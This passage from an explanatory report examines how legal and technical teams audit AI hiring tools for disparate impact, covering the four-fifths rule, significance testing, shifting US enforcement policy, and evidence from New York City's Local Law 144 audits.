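| Treated all education debt as impossible to cancel | 1 | 0 |
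| Tightened the courts' own standards | 0 | 5 |
| Sent users with education debts to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

The computer scientists mostly found the task simple. They spent a median of about 7 minutes on legal research, compared with about 31 for the law students, and they tended to take the statute's words at face value. Several teams concluded that people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan. One pair thought this "doesn't seem right" but decided it was what the text meant. Others thought anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy.

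The pair of computer scientists who built a correct tool began with the same kind of mistake. One partner thought the three provisions depended on one another. The other looked up the statute, found an explanation from the National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit, and argued until the first partner agreed. When other pairs divided the legal research, each partner simply accepted what the other reported.

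### Why the flowcharts and outlines failed

The law students in the mixed pairs did not misstate the law when they discussed it directly, but they had difficulty getting it into the program. They usually began by explaining the design aloud, and their partners often repeated it back wrongly. One student explained that a "yes" to the first question meant the tool was finished, and the computer scientist asked whether it then went to question two. After a few such exchanges, the students wrote their instructions down. Five of the six pairs came to rely on a written design, most commonly an outline of questions with notes on what should follow each answer. Some pairs used formal logic or pseudocode, and one used a flowchart.

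Writing the design down reduced misquotation but still left gaps. One outline left out whether the tool should stop or continue after a "yes" to the third question. Several law students gave no instructions for people with more than one type of debt, so their partners had to guess. One student's flowchart ended as soon as someone reported a debt from fraud, so a person who also had a student loan would not have learned that a court might cancel the loan. Escher and colleagues could not tell whether the student had misunderstood the law or only failed to express it in the flowchart.

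The computer scientists also treated the written design as final, and some kept following it after their partners had corrected it aloud. When one law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question, the computer scientist said any problem must be in the outline. The student could not express the correction in the outline's terms, so the pair left the tool as it was. Even a clear instruction could disappear at the next stage, because the computer scientist working from the flowchart removed some of its messages and connections and added others.

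Testing might have exposed these errors, but the law students mostly stayed out of it. In three of the six mixed pairs, the law student took no part. The computer scientists tested the tools while fixing bugs, so the work looked technical, and one law student told a partner that "it doesn't seem like you need my help". In another pair, an error appeared during testing. The computer scientist ran the program again with slightly different answers, did not see the error and said that the tool worked, and the law student agreed to submit it. A law student could have found the most common mistake without reading code, by entering details for a person with two debts and checking whether the tool gave advice on both.

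The mixed pair that succeeded returned to the law throughout the session. The law student read aloud from court decisions, including one about an unemployed debtor with nerve damage from diabetes whom the court considered able to do sedentary work. The computer scientist asked questions, and the answers changed the design. The law student also asked what each program file did and learned enough to write the final instructions as pseudocode, with explicit "if" and "else if" branches. The finished tool produced advice for each debt separately and then joined the pieces, so it could handle any combination of debts.

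This pair's success is a good reason to learn something about the other person's field, but one case can't show that their long conversation caused the success. In another mixed pair, the law student spent over 20 minutes explaining the statute with hypothetical examples, and their tool still had the wrong structure. The law student in the successful pair had also learned how the program worked, which may have mattered more than the time spent on the law, though two pairs are too few to tell.

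### Lawyers who simplify the law for the computer

US courts have two main standards for "undue hardship". Under the stricter one, which most federal appeals courts follow, debtors must prove that they cannot maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Under the more lenient standard, judges weigh all the relevant circumstances.

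No team of computer scientists recognised that the phrase was ambiguous, even though three teams found the stricter standard in their research. All the law students recognised the ambiguity, but most then made the law harsher because they believed that a computer needs sharp categories. Half the mixed pairs used only the stricter standard. Many law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have often cancelled the loans of people above it. One tool asked users whether they would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", but courts allow debtors some small comforts, such as a pet.

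An audit team could make the same trade. Under Title VII, an employer may have to show that a hiring practice is job-related. A legal assessor who thinks the evaluator needs a number might turn this requirement into a correlation between the tool's scores and managers' ratings, because the employer already has the ratings. The legal assessor would then have lost part of the rule before the evaluator had written anything. The correlation may be useful evidence, but managers' ratings can be biased, and a court might want to know what the job involves.

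After the task, Escher and colleagues asked the participants how they would let others use their tools. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists would have put theirs on a legal advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks use its output as the official outcome of a case. Four of the six law students accepted the website, but none accepted using the tools in court. Two computer scientists in mixed pairs had discussed the law with their partners at length, and both also refused to let their tools decide cases. One of them was in the pair that had built a correct tool.

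The study had only 25 participants, used law students instead of practising lawyers, and ran for at most five hours, including a warm-up exercise. Escher and colleagues did not require the written requirements or systematic tests that a professional software company might use, and they caution against applying the results to large commercial projects. The success rates, 1 in 9 for the computer scientists and 1 in 6 for the mixed pairs, are too uncertain to compare. One more success would have put the computer scientists ahead, at 2 in 9. Escher and colleagues are right that adding a legal expert did not lower the error rate in these teams, but six mixed pairs are too few to show that lawyers make no difference in general.

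The recordings are better evidence of how errors arise than the rates are of how often they occur. Not every mistake will carry over to a hiring audit, because the teams were building advice software and an audit produces statistics about a group. But an evaluator still depends on the same kind of instructions when writing code to decide which applicants count and what to do when two conditions apply to the same person.

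### Precise checks and open investigations

Some rules are much easier to turn into a test than others. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) divides audits into two forms on this basis. A "Bobby" audit, named after the British nickname for a constable, checks a precise condition, much as an officer checks for illegal parking. A "Sherlock" audit is an open-ended investigation into how an algorithm behaves.

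They illustrate both with a website that ranks flights. Suppose the company declares that it lists flights by cost. An auditor can write this as a logical condition on any two flights in a list of results:

if i ≤ j, then cost(flight i) ≤ cost(flight j)

Here i and j are positions in the list, so the condition means that no flight may appear above a cheaper one. The auditor runs searches and compares the prices. A single pair of flights in the wrong order proves that the company broke its own rule. Even in this case, the auditor has to interpret "cost", which may or may not include the fee for a suitcase.

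Finding no violations proves less than finding one, because an auditor can rarely try every possible input. If 300 randomly chosen searches all return results in the right order, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such searches would break the rule. That figure applies only to the kinds of search sampled, so an auditor who tried only domestic flights would learn nothing from it about international ones.

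Now suppose the company claims only to rank flights by "relevance". The auditor has no condition to check and must find out what drives the ranking. The auditor can collect many rankings and look for patterns in price, duration, departure time and airline, or build a surrogate, a model that imitates the website's algorithm, and study that instead. This might reveal that the website favours an airline it does business with. Similarly, American Airlines' SABRE reservation system once put competitors' flights on the second page of results.

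Precise checks are easier to use in court because anyone who doubts a result can repeat the check. Le Merrer and colleagues, who base their legal analysis mainly on French civil procedure, argue that such a result should carry the same weight as evidence gathered by hand. A surrogate only imitates the company's algorithm, so the company can argue that the real one behaves differently. When Le Merrer and colleagues wrote, no court had ruled on how much weight a surrogate deserves. They thought it might become decisive, like DNA in a paternity case, or remain supporting evidence, as DNA often does in a criminal trial.

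Precise checks carry a legal risk when they use real people's data. If an auditor tests a recruitment site by submitting résumés found online without their owners' consent, a French judge could refuse to consider the results. In an open investigation, the auditor can avoid much of this problem by inventing the inputs. Le Merrer and colleagues write mostly about outsiders who test a system without permission. An auditor contracted by the employer is in a safer position but must still handle applicants' data lawfully.

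Precise checks cover fewer rules. An auditor can check whether a website shows advertisements to users who declare an age below nine. A ban on "shocking videos" for the same children is much harder to check, because someone has to judge what is shocking. Le Merrer and colleagues warn that turning an unclear legal term into a test forces the auditor to interpret the term, and a judge may interpret it differently. The company's lawyers can then accept all the results and still argue that the test measured the wrong thing.

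An audit team can use an open investigation to find a problem and a precise check to confirm it. If an evaluator exploring the résumé tool suspects that it penalises career breaks, the team could require that two résumés differing only in a career break receive the same score. Le Merrer and colleagues describe a similar check that compares decisions about two people who differ only in race. If the résumés' scores differ, the employer cannot easily dispute the finding, and anyone with access to the tool can repeat the check. The legal assessor would still have to decide whether the law prohibits the penalty, since a career break is not itself a protected characteristic under Title VII. That may depend on how many more women than men have taken one, which the team cannot learn from the paired résumés.

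## Deciding what counts as a pass

An impact ratio of 0.8 is a measured value that anyone with the same records and definitions can recompute, but it does not settle whether a hiring tool is acceptable. Regulators have more employers to oversee than investigators, so they also need a screening threshold, such as four-fifths, to decide whom to examine first. A court decides a case by a legal standard, which for disparate impact means the three steps of Title VII. A finding of compliance is someone's conclusion, after applying that standard to the evidence, that a particular employer has met it. An auditor who writes "the ratio is 0.8, so the tool complies" has reached a finding without applying the legal standard.

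### How a screening threshold became a pass mark

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced how computer scientists came to skip that step. They distinguish three uses of the term "disparate impact": a body of law, a court's or regulator's finding that someone has broken it, and a formula in software. The formula comes from a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues, who defined a dataset as having disparate impact if

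Pr(selected | minority group) / Pr(selected | majority group) ≤ 0.8

Watkins and colleagues rewrote the regulators' sentence one change at a time to see how it could become this formula. The regulators had written that enforcement agencies would generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of disparate impact. The first change drops the agencies and makes the ratio the definition of disparate impact instead of evidence for it. Further changes extend the rule from hiring to any favourable decision, and from race, sex and ethnicity to any characteristic with two values. Finally, the formula compares the minority with the majority, whereas the regulators compare each group with the group that has the highest rate.

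That last change can reverse a result. Suppose 600 men and 200 women apply, and 240 men and 120 women advance. The men's selection rate is 40% and the women's is 60%. Under the regulators' wording, the men's impact ratio is 40% divided by 60%, or 0.67, so the tool needs a closer look. The formula divides the women's rate by the men's, which gives 1.5 and indicates no problem. The two also differ when the ratio is exactly 0.8, as it was in the résumé audit. The formula counts that as disparate impact, but the regulators' wording does not, because they wrote "less than".

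The formula's result also depends on which outcome the programmer calls favourable. If 98% of men and 96% of women pass a screen, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is about 0.98, but the women's rejection rate is twice the men's.

In February 2022, six of the seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues examined suggested a threshold of 80%. In the Aequitas documentation, this screening threshold became a finding of compliance: an audit "will pass" if a group's figure is between 80% and 125% of the reference group's. Aequitas also applied this band to other measures, such as false positive rates. The documentation for Audit-AI, from the hiring-software company pymetrics, described 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", although the EEOC itself calls the rule a rule of thumb. Some vendors also used the threshold in products for lenders, although Watkins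 and colleagues found no evidence that lending regulators had adopted it.

Unlike the other toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and used the 80% from IBM's toolkit instead. They count at least 600,000 downloads of these toolkits and worry about the scale of the error, but about 390,000 of those downloads were of Fairlearn. Their evidence is also about what the documentation told users, and it is unknown how many people then made a false legal claim.

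### 20,000 applicants and 40 applicants

The four-fifths rule takes no account of how many people applied. Consider a large employer and a small one that use similar software:

| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men who advanced | 5,000 of 10,000 | 10 of 20 |
| Women who advanced | 4,500 of 10,000 | 7 of 20 |
| Women's impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Difference in selection rates | 5 percentage points | 15 percentage points |
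| Difference in standard errors | about 7.1 | about 1.0 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.33 to 1.47 |

A standard error here is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce if men and women really had the same prospects. An evaluator can calculate it as

√[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the selection rate for everyone together and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women. For the large employer p is 0.475 and the standard error is about 0.007, so a gap of 0.05 is about 7 standard errors. For the small employer p is 0.425 and the standard error is about 0.156, so a gap of 0.15 is slightly less than 1.

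Someone working from a four-fifths checklist would pass the large employer and fail the small one. A statistician would be far more confident of a problem at the large employer. Chance would produce a gap of 7 standard errors less than once in 100 billion samples, and 500 more women would have advanced if their rate had matched the men's. The statistician would not clear the small employer either, because its data are too thin to rule out women doing much worse than men, or somewhat better. One more successful woman would have raised its ratio to 0.80.

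A court would probably side with the statistician on the first step of a disparate-impact claim. According to Watkins and colleagues, courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule. The Uniform Guidelines provide for both examples. A smaller difference may still be adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not be if it is based on small numbers. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a case about the hiring of black teachers, the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as grounds for suspicion, but warned that the usefulness of statistics depends on the surrounding facts. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court let black police officers rely on a statistically significant difference in drug-test results even though the ratio of the pass rates was well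 above 0.8.

The large employer would therefore probably have to justify its software, and the small employer's applicants would probably need more evidence than these figures. Neither outcome is certain. Lawyers could dispute who belongs among the 10,000, and Watkins and colleagues note that some claims have failed because the plaintiffs compared themselves with too broad a population. Two accepted tests can also give different results, and the judge then has to choose between the tests.

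Replacing the four-fifths rule with a requirement of "no significant difference" would create the opposite problem, because it would be strict for large employers and very lenient for small ones. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, rates of 50% for men and 48.6% for women differ significantly at the usual 5% level, although their ratio is 0.97. With 20 men and 20 women, and the men's rate still at 50%, the women's rate would have to fall to about 10% for the test to detect the gap 80% of the time.

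### What federal agencies now enforce

If the large employer has to justify its software, the result depends on what "job related" and "business necessity" mean, and federal policy on that has changed since 2025. An executive order in April 2025 directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Office of Rep. Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees labour law, noted reports in September 2025 that the EEOC would stop investigating complaints that allege only disparate impact. The June 2026 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel then narrowed how the federal government interprets the doctrine.

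Under the Uniform Guidelines, the large employer would need a validation study. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study showing that scores predict job performance, and 19 or 25 for the other two accepted kinds of study. Under the office's own opinion, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and only arbitrary ones with "no plausible job-relatedness" can create liability. An employer with an ordinary business reason for using its software would usually win.

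Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. The opinion's examples of presumptively job-related procedures are mostly familiar, such as aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores, and people can say roughly what these measure. A model that ranks résumés by patterns in past decisions may come with no explanation of what it measures, so the legal assessor should ask the evaluator for one whichever reading applies.

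The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion leaves private lawsuits under Title VII and claims under state law in place. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers. An employer that stops testing because the EEOC has lost interest could still be sued by a rejected applicant.

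The EEOC's plan to rescind the guidelines would also have a limited effect. The four-fifths rule never bound courts, because Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. According to the EEOC's summary, quoted in the National Law Review, the change would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines.

Two related proposals could matter more to auditors because they concern evidence. One would end the duty to keep validation documents. The other, which the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose, would end the agency's collection of workforce demographic reports. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Commissioner Kotagal objected that employers and investigators still need such data for disparate-impact analyses and validation studies. Audit contracts may soon have to require records that the government now requires employers to keep.

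In a report for the large employer, auditors could reasonably conclude that the software has a business reason behind it, which may be enough under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading. They could also conclude in the same report that nobody has validated the software, which would leave the employer legally exposed under the guidelines' approach.

### Who sets the criterion, and when

An auditor who can choose the criterion after seeing the results can pass both employers by citing the ratio of 0.90 for the large one and the lack of statistical significance for the small one, or fail both by swapping the criteria. Each choice is defensible, so a reader of the report would have trouble spotting the manipulation.

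Gerchick and colleagues describe a related worry called "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or models that give the most flattering figures. They compare it to p-hacking, where a scientist tries many analyses and reports the one that worked. An auditor can do this without being dishonest. Someone who sees a ratio of 0.78 is likely to look harder for a reason to exclude incomplete applications than someone who sees 0.85.

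The legal assessor should therefore write the pass criterion, and the evaluator should agree to it, before anyone calculates a selection rate by sex. At this stage, the evaluator mainly works out how large a gap must be for the expected data to reveal it. If the small employer expects 40 applicants, the evaluator can warn that a significance test will detect only extreme differences. This warning is better given before the results are in, because afterwards it can look like an excuse. The assessor can then ask for several years of data or accept that the audit may end without a conclusion.

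Sometimes the team has to change the criterion later, for instance because the employer supplies records for far fewer people than it promised. The report should then give the result under both the old and new criteria, with the date of the change and the reason for it. Timing matters just as much when a lender decides how much accuracy to give up for a fairer model, or when an AI developer decides what level of capability calls for stronger safeguards.

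It would be better still if audit teams did not each choose their own criterion. When they do, an employer can hire the auditor with the easiest one, which is called opinion shopping in finance. Lam and colleagues say that little or nothing prevents this in AI auditing, and that an auditor who adopts stricter rules takes a business risk. A regulator or an independent standards body could set one criterion for everybody, but Lam and colleagues warn that companies may capture the standard-setting process. Lawmakers can also decline to choose, as New York City's did when they required bias audits without setting a threshold.

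### Breaking a law into checkable requirements

Lam and colleagues tried to fill that gap by splitting New York's law into 14 criteria, most with detailed sub-criteria. Eight concern the disparate-impact analysis, three concern governance (who in the organisation is responsible for the tool's risks) and three concern risk assessment.

The criteria for the analysis mostly require the auditee to state and defend its choices. It must justify the outcome it counts as positive, such as an interview or a job offer, and list every setting users can change that affects who advances. If it leaves out a group that makes up less than 2% of the sample, it must explain why and still disclose the group's size and selection rate. If a group's ratio is below 0.8, the auditee must justify the group's disadvantage, but the ratio alone does not mean it fails the audit. This restores the four-fifths rule to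 something like its original use.

Under the governance criteria, the auditee must name a person or committee accountable for the risk of disparate impact and define that party's duties. The party must have enough influence to get the product changed. The auditee must also show that the party was already carrying out its duties before the audit began, which makes it harder to set up a committee just for the audit. The risk assessment must consider the tool from the viewpoints of several affected groups and rate each risk on more than one dimension, such as likelihood and severity.

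The law explicitly requires only the disparate-impact analysis. Lam and colleagues added the rest because they think nobody can judge the quality of that analysis without knowing how the organisation manages the tool. In their example, software lists candidates over several pages, and recruiters mostly contact people on the first. The auditor who finds this in the risk assessment should tell the auditor checking the statistics, who can then check whether the impact ratio reflects a candidate's place in the list. If the evaluator counted everyone on the list as selected, the ratio could look excellent even if women rarely appeared on the first page.

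The two employers show what the criteria leave open. The small employer would have to explain its ratio of 0.70, even though chance alone may explain it. The large employer would have to calculate statistical significance, but the criteria do not specify what follows from a significant result. Because its ratio is above 0.8, it could pass without explaining a gap of 7 standard errors. The criteria also prescribe one test for samples of 30 or more and another for smaller ones, but do not specify whether the sample is each group or the total. The small employer has 20 in each group and 40 in all, so either test could apply. Its gap is far from significant on both, but the choice of test could matter in a closer case.

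A pass under this framework means that the auditee analysed its tool carefully and has someone in charge of the risks. Readers could easily take it to mean that the tool treats men and women equally. Lam and colleagues admit that AI auditing has no established set of outcomes that readers understand. Financial auditors, by contrast, have four standard opinions, including a "disclaimer of opinion", in which the auditor explains why they cannot reach a view. BABL AI has used the framework in its own audits since 2022, and Lam and colleagues acknowledge a business interest in audits becoming common.

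### Fixed numbers or expert judgement

People who favour fixed numerical criteria value consistency. Two auditors with the same data will reach the same result, an employer can find out in advance what it has to achieve, and a rejected applicant's lawyer can check the arithmetic. Numerical criteria also take little work to apply, which is one reason regulators with few staff use the four-fifths rule outside court.

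Critics answer that companies will aim at the number. Feldman and colleagues' paper also included a technique for altering a dataset until it satisfies the formula, and many toolkits offer it. Watkins and colleagues object that users may then think they have removed the discrimination when they have only changed the ratio. The Office of Legal Counsel objects instead that employers under pressure to avoid a disparity will make decisions by race. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. An audit team that tells an employer to "get the ratio above 0.8" could push it towards the same mistake.

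Fixed criteria can also fit badly or go out of date. Lam and colleagues rely on the Labor Department's version of the Uniform Guidelines for the groups an audit must compare, but the department rescinded that version in October 2026. They also rely on banking guidance, which regulators withdrew in April, for the influence the accountable party must have. The requirements may still be sensible, but an auditor can no longer defend them by citing those documents as current.

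Defenders of fixed criteria can accept much of this and ask for better criteria. Several published requirements are harder to game than a single ratio, and a standards body can revise them. Lam and colleagues concede that a company could reverse-engineer their criteria to game an audit, though they don't expect this to be an immediate problem. Defenders can also point out that expert judgement is open to manipulation, since an employer can find a sympathetic expert more easily than a favourable metric.

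Expert judgement can deal with problems that the criteria did not anticipate. An expert can see that 40 applicants are too few, that interviews are the wrong outcome to count, or that recruiters never look at page two. But a second expert may disagree, and specialists differ even on which mathematical definition of fairness to use. Lam and colleagues report that auditors learn to make such judgements largely on the job, with little formal training. When the result depends on judgement, an employer that fails may never learn what would have been enough to pass.

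Those who trust experts reply that judges also exercise judgement, and people can still contest their decisions. People can do so largely because judges publish their reasons and a higher court can review the decisions. Auditors could explain their reasons just as fully, but an applicant who disagrees with an audit usually has nobody to appeal to. Better training would make experts more consistent, but it would not give applicants a way to appeal.

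The original four-fifths rule combined the two approaches by using a number to decide when to start an inquiry and leaving the conclusion to people. The résumé audit could do the same. Before seeing any results, the team might agree to draw no conclusion if either group had fewer than 100 people. Otherwise, if the ratio was below 0.8 or the gap was more than two standard errors, the employer would have to provide evidence that the software's rankings relate to the job, and the legal assessor would judge that evidence in writing. Under these rules, the large employer would have to justify its software, and the audit of the small one would reach no conclusion until more people applied. The employer in the résumé example would pass narrowly, with a ratio of exactly 0.8 and a gap of about 1.4 standard errors.

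## Gathering the data and reviewing the results in hiring audits

The team auditing the résumé tool can agree on its test and pass criterion in advance, but the employer and the software vendor hold the records. New York City's hiring audits are a good example of how auditors obtain and use such records, because employers must post the results online and researchers have collected them.

### What Local Law 144 requires

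Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool to assess candidates for jobs in the city or for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules. It published two drafts and held a hearing on each before adopting the final version (DCWP, 2023). Enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

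According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor must at least calculate results for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. These results are selection rates for a tool that decides who advances, and scoring rates for a tool that gives scores. A scoring rate is the share of a group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then calculates impact ratios, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

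The employer posts a summary with each group's size, rate and ratio, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 a day.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Anti-discrimination laws still apply, but DCWP does not enforce them and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) describes the reasoning behind this design, which was that applicants would use the results to make better-informed choices and employers would seek fairer tools to protect their reputations. Local Law 144 therefore requires the technical evaluator's half of an audit but not the legal assessor's.

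### Employers decide whether the law applies

A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. If recruiters give the software's score the same weight as a phone interview, the employer can treat the tool as exempt.

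Employers make this decision themselves, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. Groves and colleagues point out that two employers could use the same model and reach different answers, because the answer depends on how recruiters work. An engineer can't find the answer in the code, and a lawyer who asks the personnel department will hear the official policy, which may differ from what recruiters do when 500 applications arrive at once.

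The engineer and the lawyer could work together to compare the tool's rankings with the interview records. If recruiters almost never interview anyone outside the top tenth, the score probably outweighs everything else, unless the recruiters' other criteria favour the same people.

Groves and colleagues read 46 comments from the last round of consultation on the draft rules. Civil society groups frequently asked DCWP to remove the phrase "substantially assist", predicting that employers would declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted the phrase to stay, and DCWP kept it.

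An employer with no posted audit may be breaking the law, may have judged its tool exempt, or may not use such a tool. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, while an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. Nobody can calculate a violation rate from these figures without knowing how recruiters at each company use the software.

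### Auditors who could not get the data

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working with the law. They had invited 42, and some firms with published audits declined. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what kinds of problems auditors meet than of how common each problem is.

The participants disagreed about what an auditor does. Some helped companies prepare, for instance by organising their data, while others calculated the ratios and wrote the report. A third role included advising on how to reduce any disparities, and a fourth was certifying that an audit was sound. Several people combined roles. Participants from law firms might also judge whether the client was complying with the law. An employer that hired only statisticians would not get this legal judgement, but its managers could easily assume that a "bias audit"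 included it.

Participants also disagreed about independence. One said that working closely with clients on their data made for a better audit. Others thought that an auditor who gives advice is no longer an auditor, and two cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some employers had done early audits in-house, reasoning that another department counted as independent. Under DCWP's guidance, no one who works for the employer or the vendor counts as independent. But the agency does not approve auditors, so no one checks their independence before an audit begins.

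The law requires the employer to get an audit, but often only the vendor has the records an auditor needs. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reports that the original plan also covered vendors and developers. According to Groves and colleagues, the city dropped them mainly because few are based there and its jurisdiction is limited. The auditor and the employer therefore have to persuade the vendor to hand over data. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive information, and their non-disclosure agreements with employers made it harder to get the data. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor".

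One participant said that some employers were also "frugal" with their data and gave full access only after the first results suggested a problem. This is understandable, but it biases the process, because employers supply more records after a bad early result, which may improve the figure, and have no reason to supply records that might worsen a good one.

Even with full access, an auditor has a lot of freedom in choosing which records to use. DCWP does not require the data to cover a specific period or region, although the summary should explain any limit. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". A reader of the posted summary would see the ratio and perhaps a date range, but could not tell which rows the auditor had left out.

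### Guessing who is a woman

Many employers don't know the sex or race of everyone who applies. One participant described clients who had never collected this information because it was sensitive, and then argued that their tools could not be biased. DCWP forbids auditors to guess the missing data or infer it with software, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that people still infer race and sex from names.

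Wrong guesses about which group applicants belong to tend to make a disparity look smaller, because they mix the groups together. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 50% of the men and 38% of the women advance. The true ratio is 0.76. If an auditor who infers gender from names mislabels a fifth of each group at random, the apparent rates become 47.6% for "men" and 40.4% for "women", and the ratio rises to 0.85. That is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, so the tool would no longer attract a closer look under that rule.

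One client in the interviews had no data on gender and assumed an even split, because the US population is roughly half male and half female. If the client made the same assumption about the people who advanced, the ratio would be 1.0 whatever the tool had done. The arithmetic would be correct, so to catch the error, the legal assessor would have to ask how the employer knew each applicant's sex, and a table of results doesn't prompt that question.

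### A vendor that cooperated

A vendor that wants an audit can remove most of the obstacles to access. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson and colleagues described what they called a cooperative audit of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with computer games. The company paid for the work and gave the outside researchers access to its source code, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper.

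The company and the researchers agreed on the scope of the audit, which centred on whether the company checked each model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it, as it had promised. The researchers had access to the code, so they could look for ways that check might fail, which no one can do from a published table of ratios. The audit did not set out to determine whether the games measured anything relevant to a job.

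A written scope has a clear advantage over the New York arrangement, where an auditor may learn only halfway through that the vendor won't release some information. Readers can also see which questions the auditors took on, although the auditee has a say in choosing them. For a legal assessor, the pymetrics audit is relevant to the first step of a disparate-impact claim, unequal effect, but does not address the employer's business justification.

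### Pooled records and random scores

Gerchick and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits. They counted the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the reports and extracting the data, partly because the city keeps no public collection.

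Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. An employer may rely on records pooled from several employers if it contributed some of its own or is using the tool for the first time. DCWP does not require the employers in the pool to have hired for similar jobs.

Pooling data from several employers can hide one employer's results. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a small company, and 50 men and 25 women advance. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.50. The vendor's other clients had 5,000 applicants of each sex, and half of each group advanced. In the pooled data, 2,525 of 5,100 women and 2,550 of 5,100 men advanced, for a ratio of 0.99. The rule allows the small company to post that ratio because it contributed its data.

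Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. They also found what they call silent duplicates, identical results in reports posted by different employers. Audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, appeared to share some of the same underlying analyses. Legitimate pooling of data could explain this, but the reason was not clear from the reports. An applicant comparing two of these companies might mistake the same figures for separate results.

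Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when an employer has too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP let auditors decide what that phrase meant and which test data to use, to allow for "flexibility and development of best practices". Some auditors chose poor test data. In one audit, applicants' scores came from a random-number function. About half of every group will score above the median when scores are random, so the ratios reflect only the random-number function. Another set of test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

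A lawyer reading either summary would find the required ratios and might see nothing wrong, but an engineer would spot the problem at once from the code or a description of how the auditor made the data. In 9% of the reports, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell what kind of data the auditor had used.

### Scores above the median

The required measure for scoring tools can also fail to reflect how employers use the scores. Under the rules, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median, but an employer with 200 applicants and a few openings won't interview the top 100.

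Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1.0. The employer then interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores, 16 men and 4 women. The interview rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, so the ratio is 0.25. Both ratios come from the same scores, but the auditor only has to publish the first.

While writing the rules, DCWP changed the measure from one based on the average score to one based on the median. One participant told Groves and colleagues that this change had caused delays and extra work. Neither version uses the employer's own cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report disparities across the whole range of scores. In the résumé audit, the legal assessor could prevent the error more simply by naming the invitation to interview as the decision to examine.

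### Choosing the comparison group

An impact ratio under Local Law 144 compares each group with whichever group did best, so the auditor can't name the reference group before seeing the results. One participant told Groves and colleagues that this conflicts with older practice, in which analysts choose the groups to compare beforehand. The participant thought that statistical validity goes "out the window" and that auditors can pick data that make a system look unbiased.

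Choosing the most successful group as the baseline after seeing the results can produce a disparity by chance alone. Suppose there are seven racial and ethnic groups of 50 applicants each, and every applicant has a 50% chance of advancing. The highest group's rate will typically be near 60% and the lowest near 40%, for a ratio of about 0.68.

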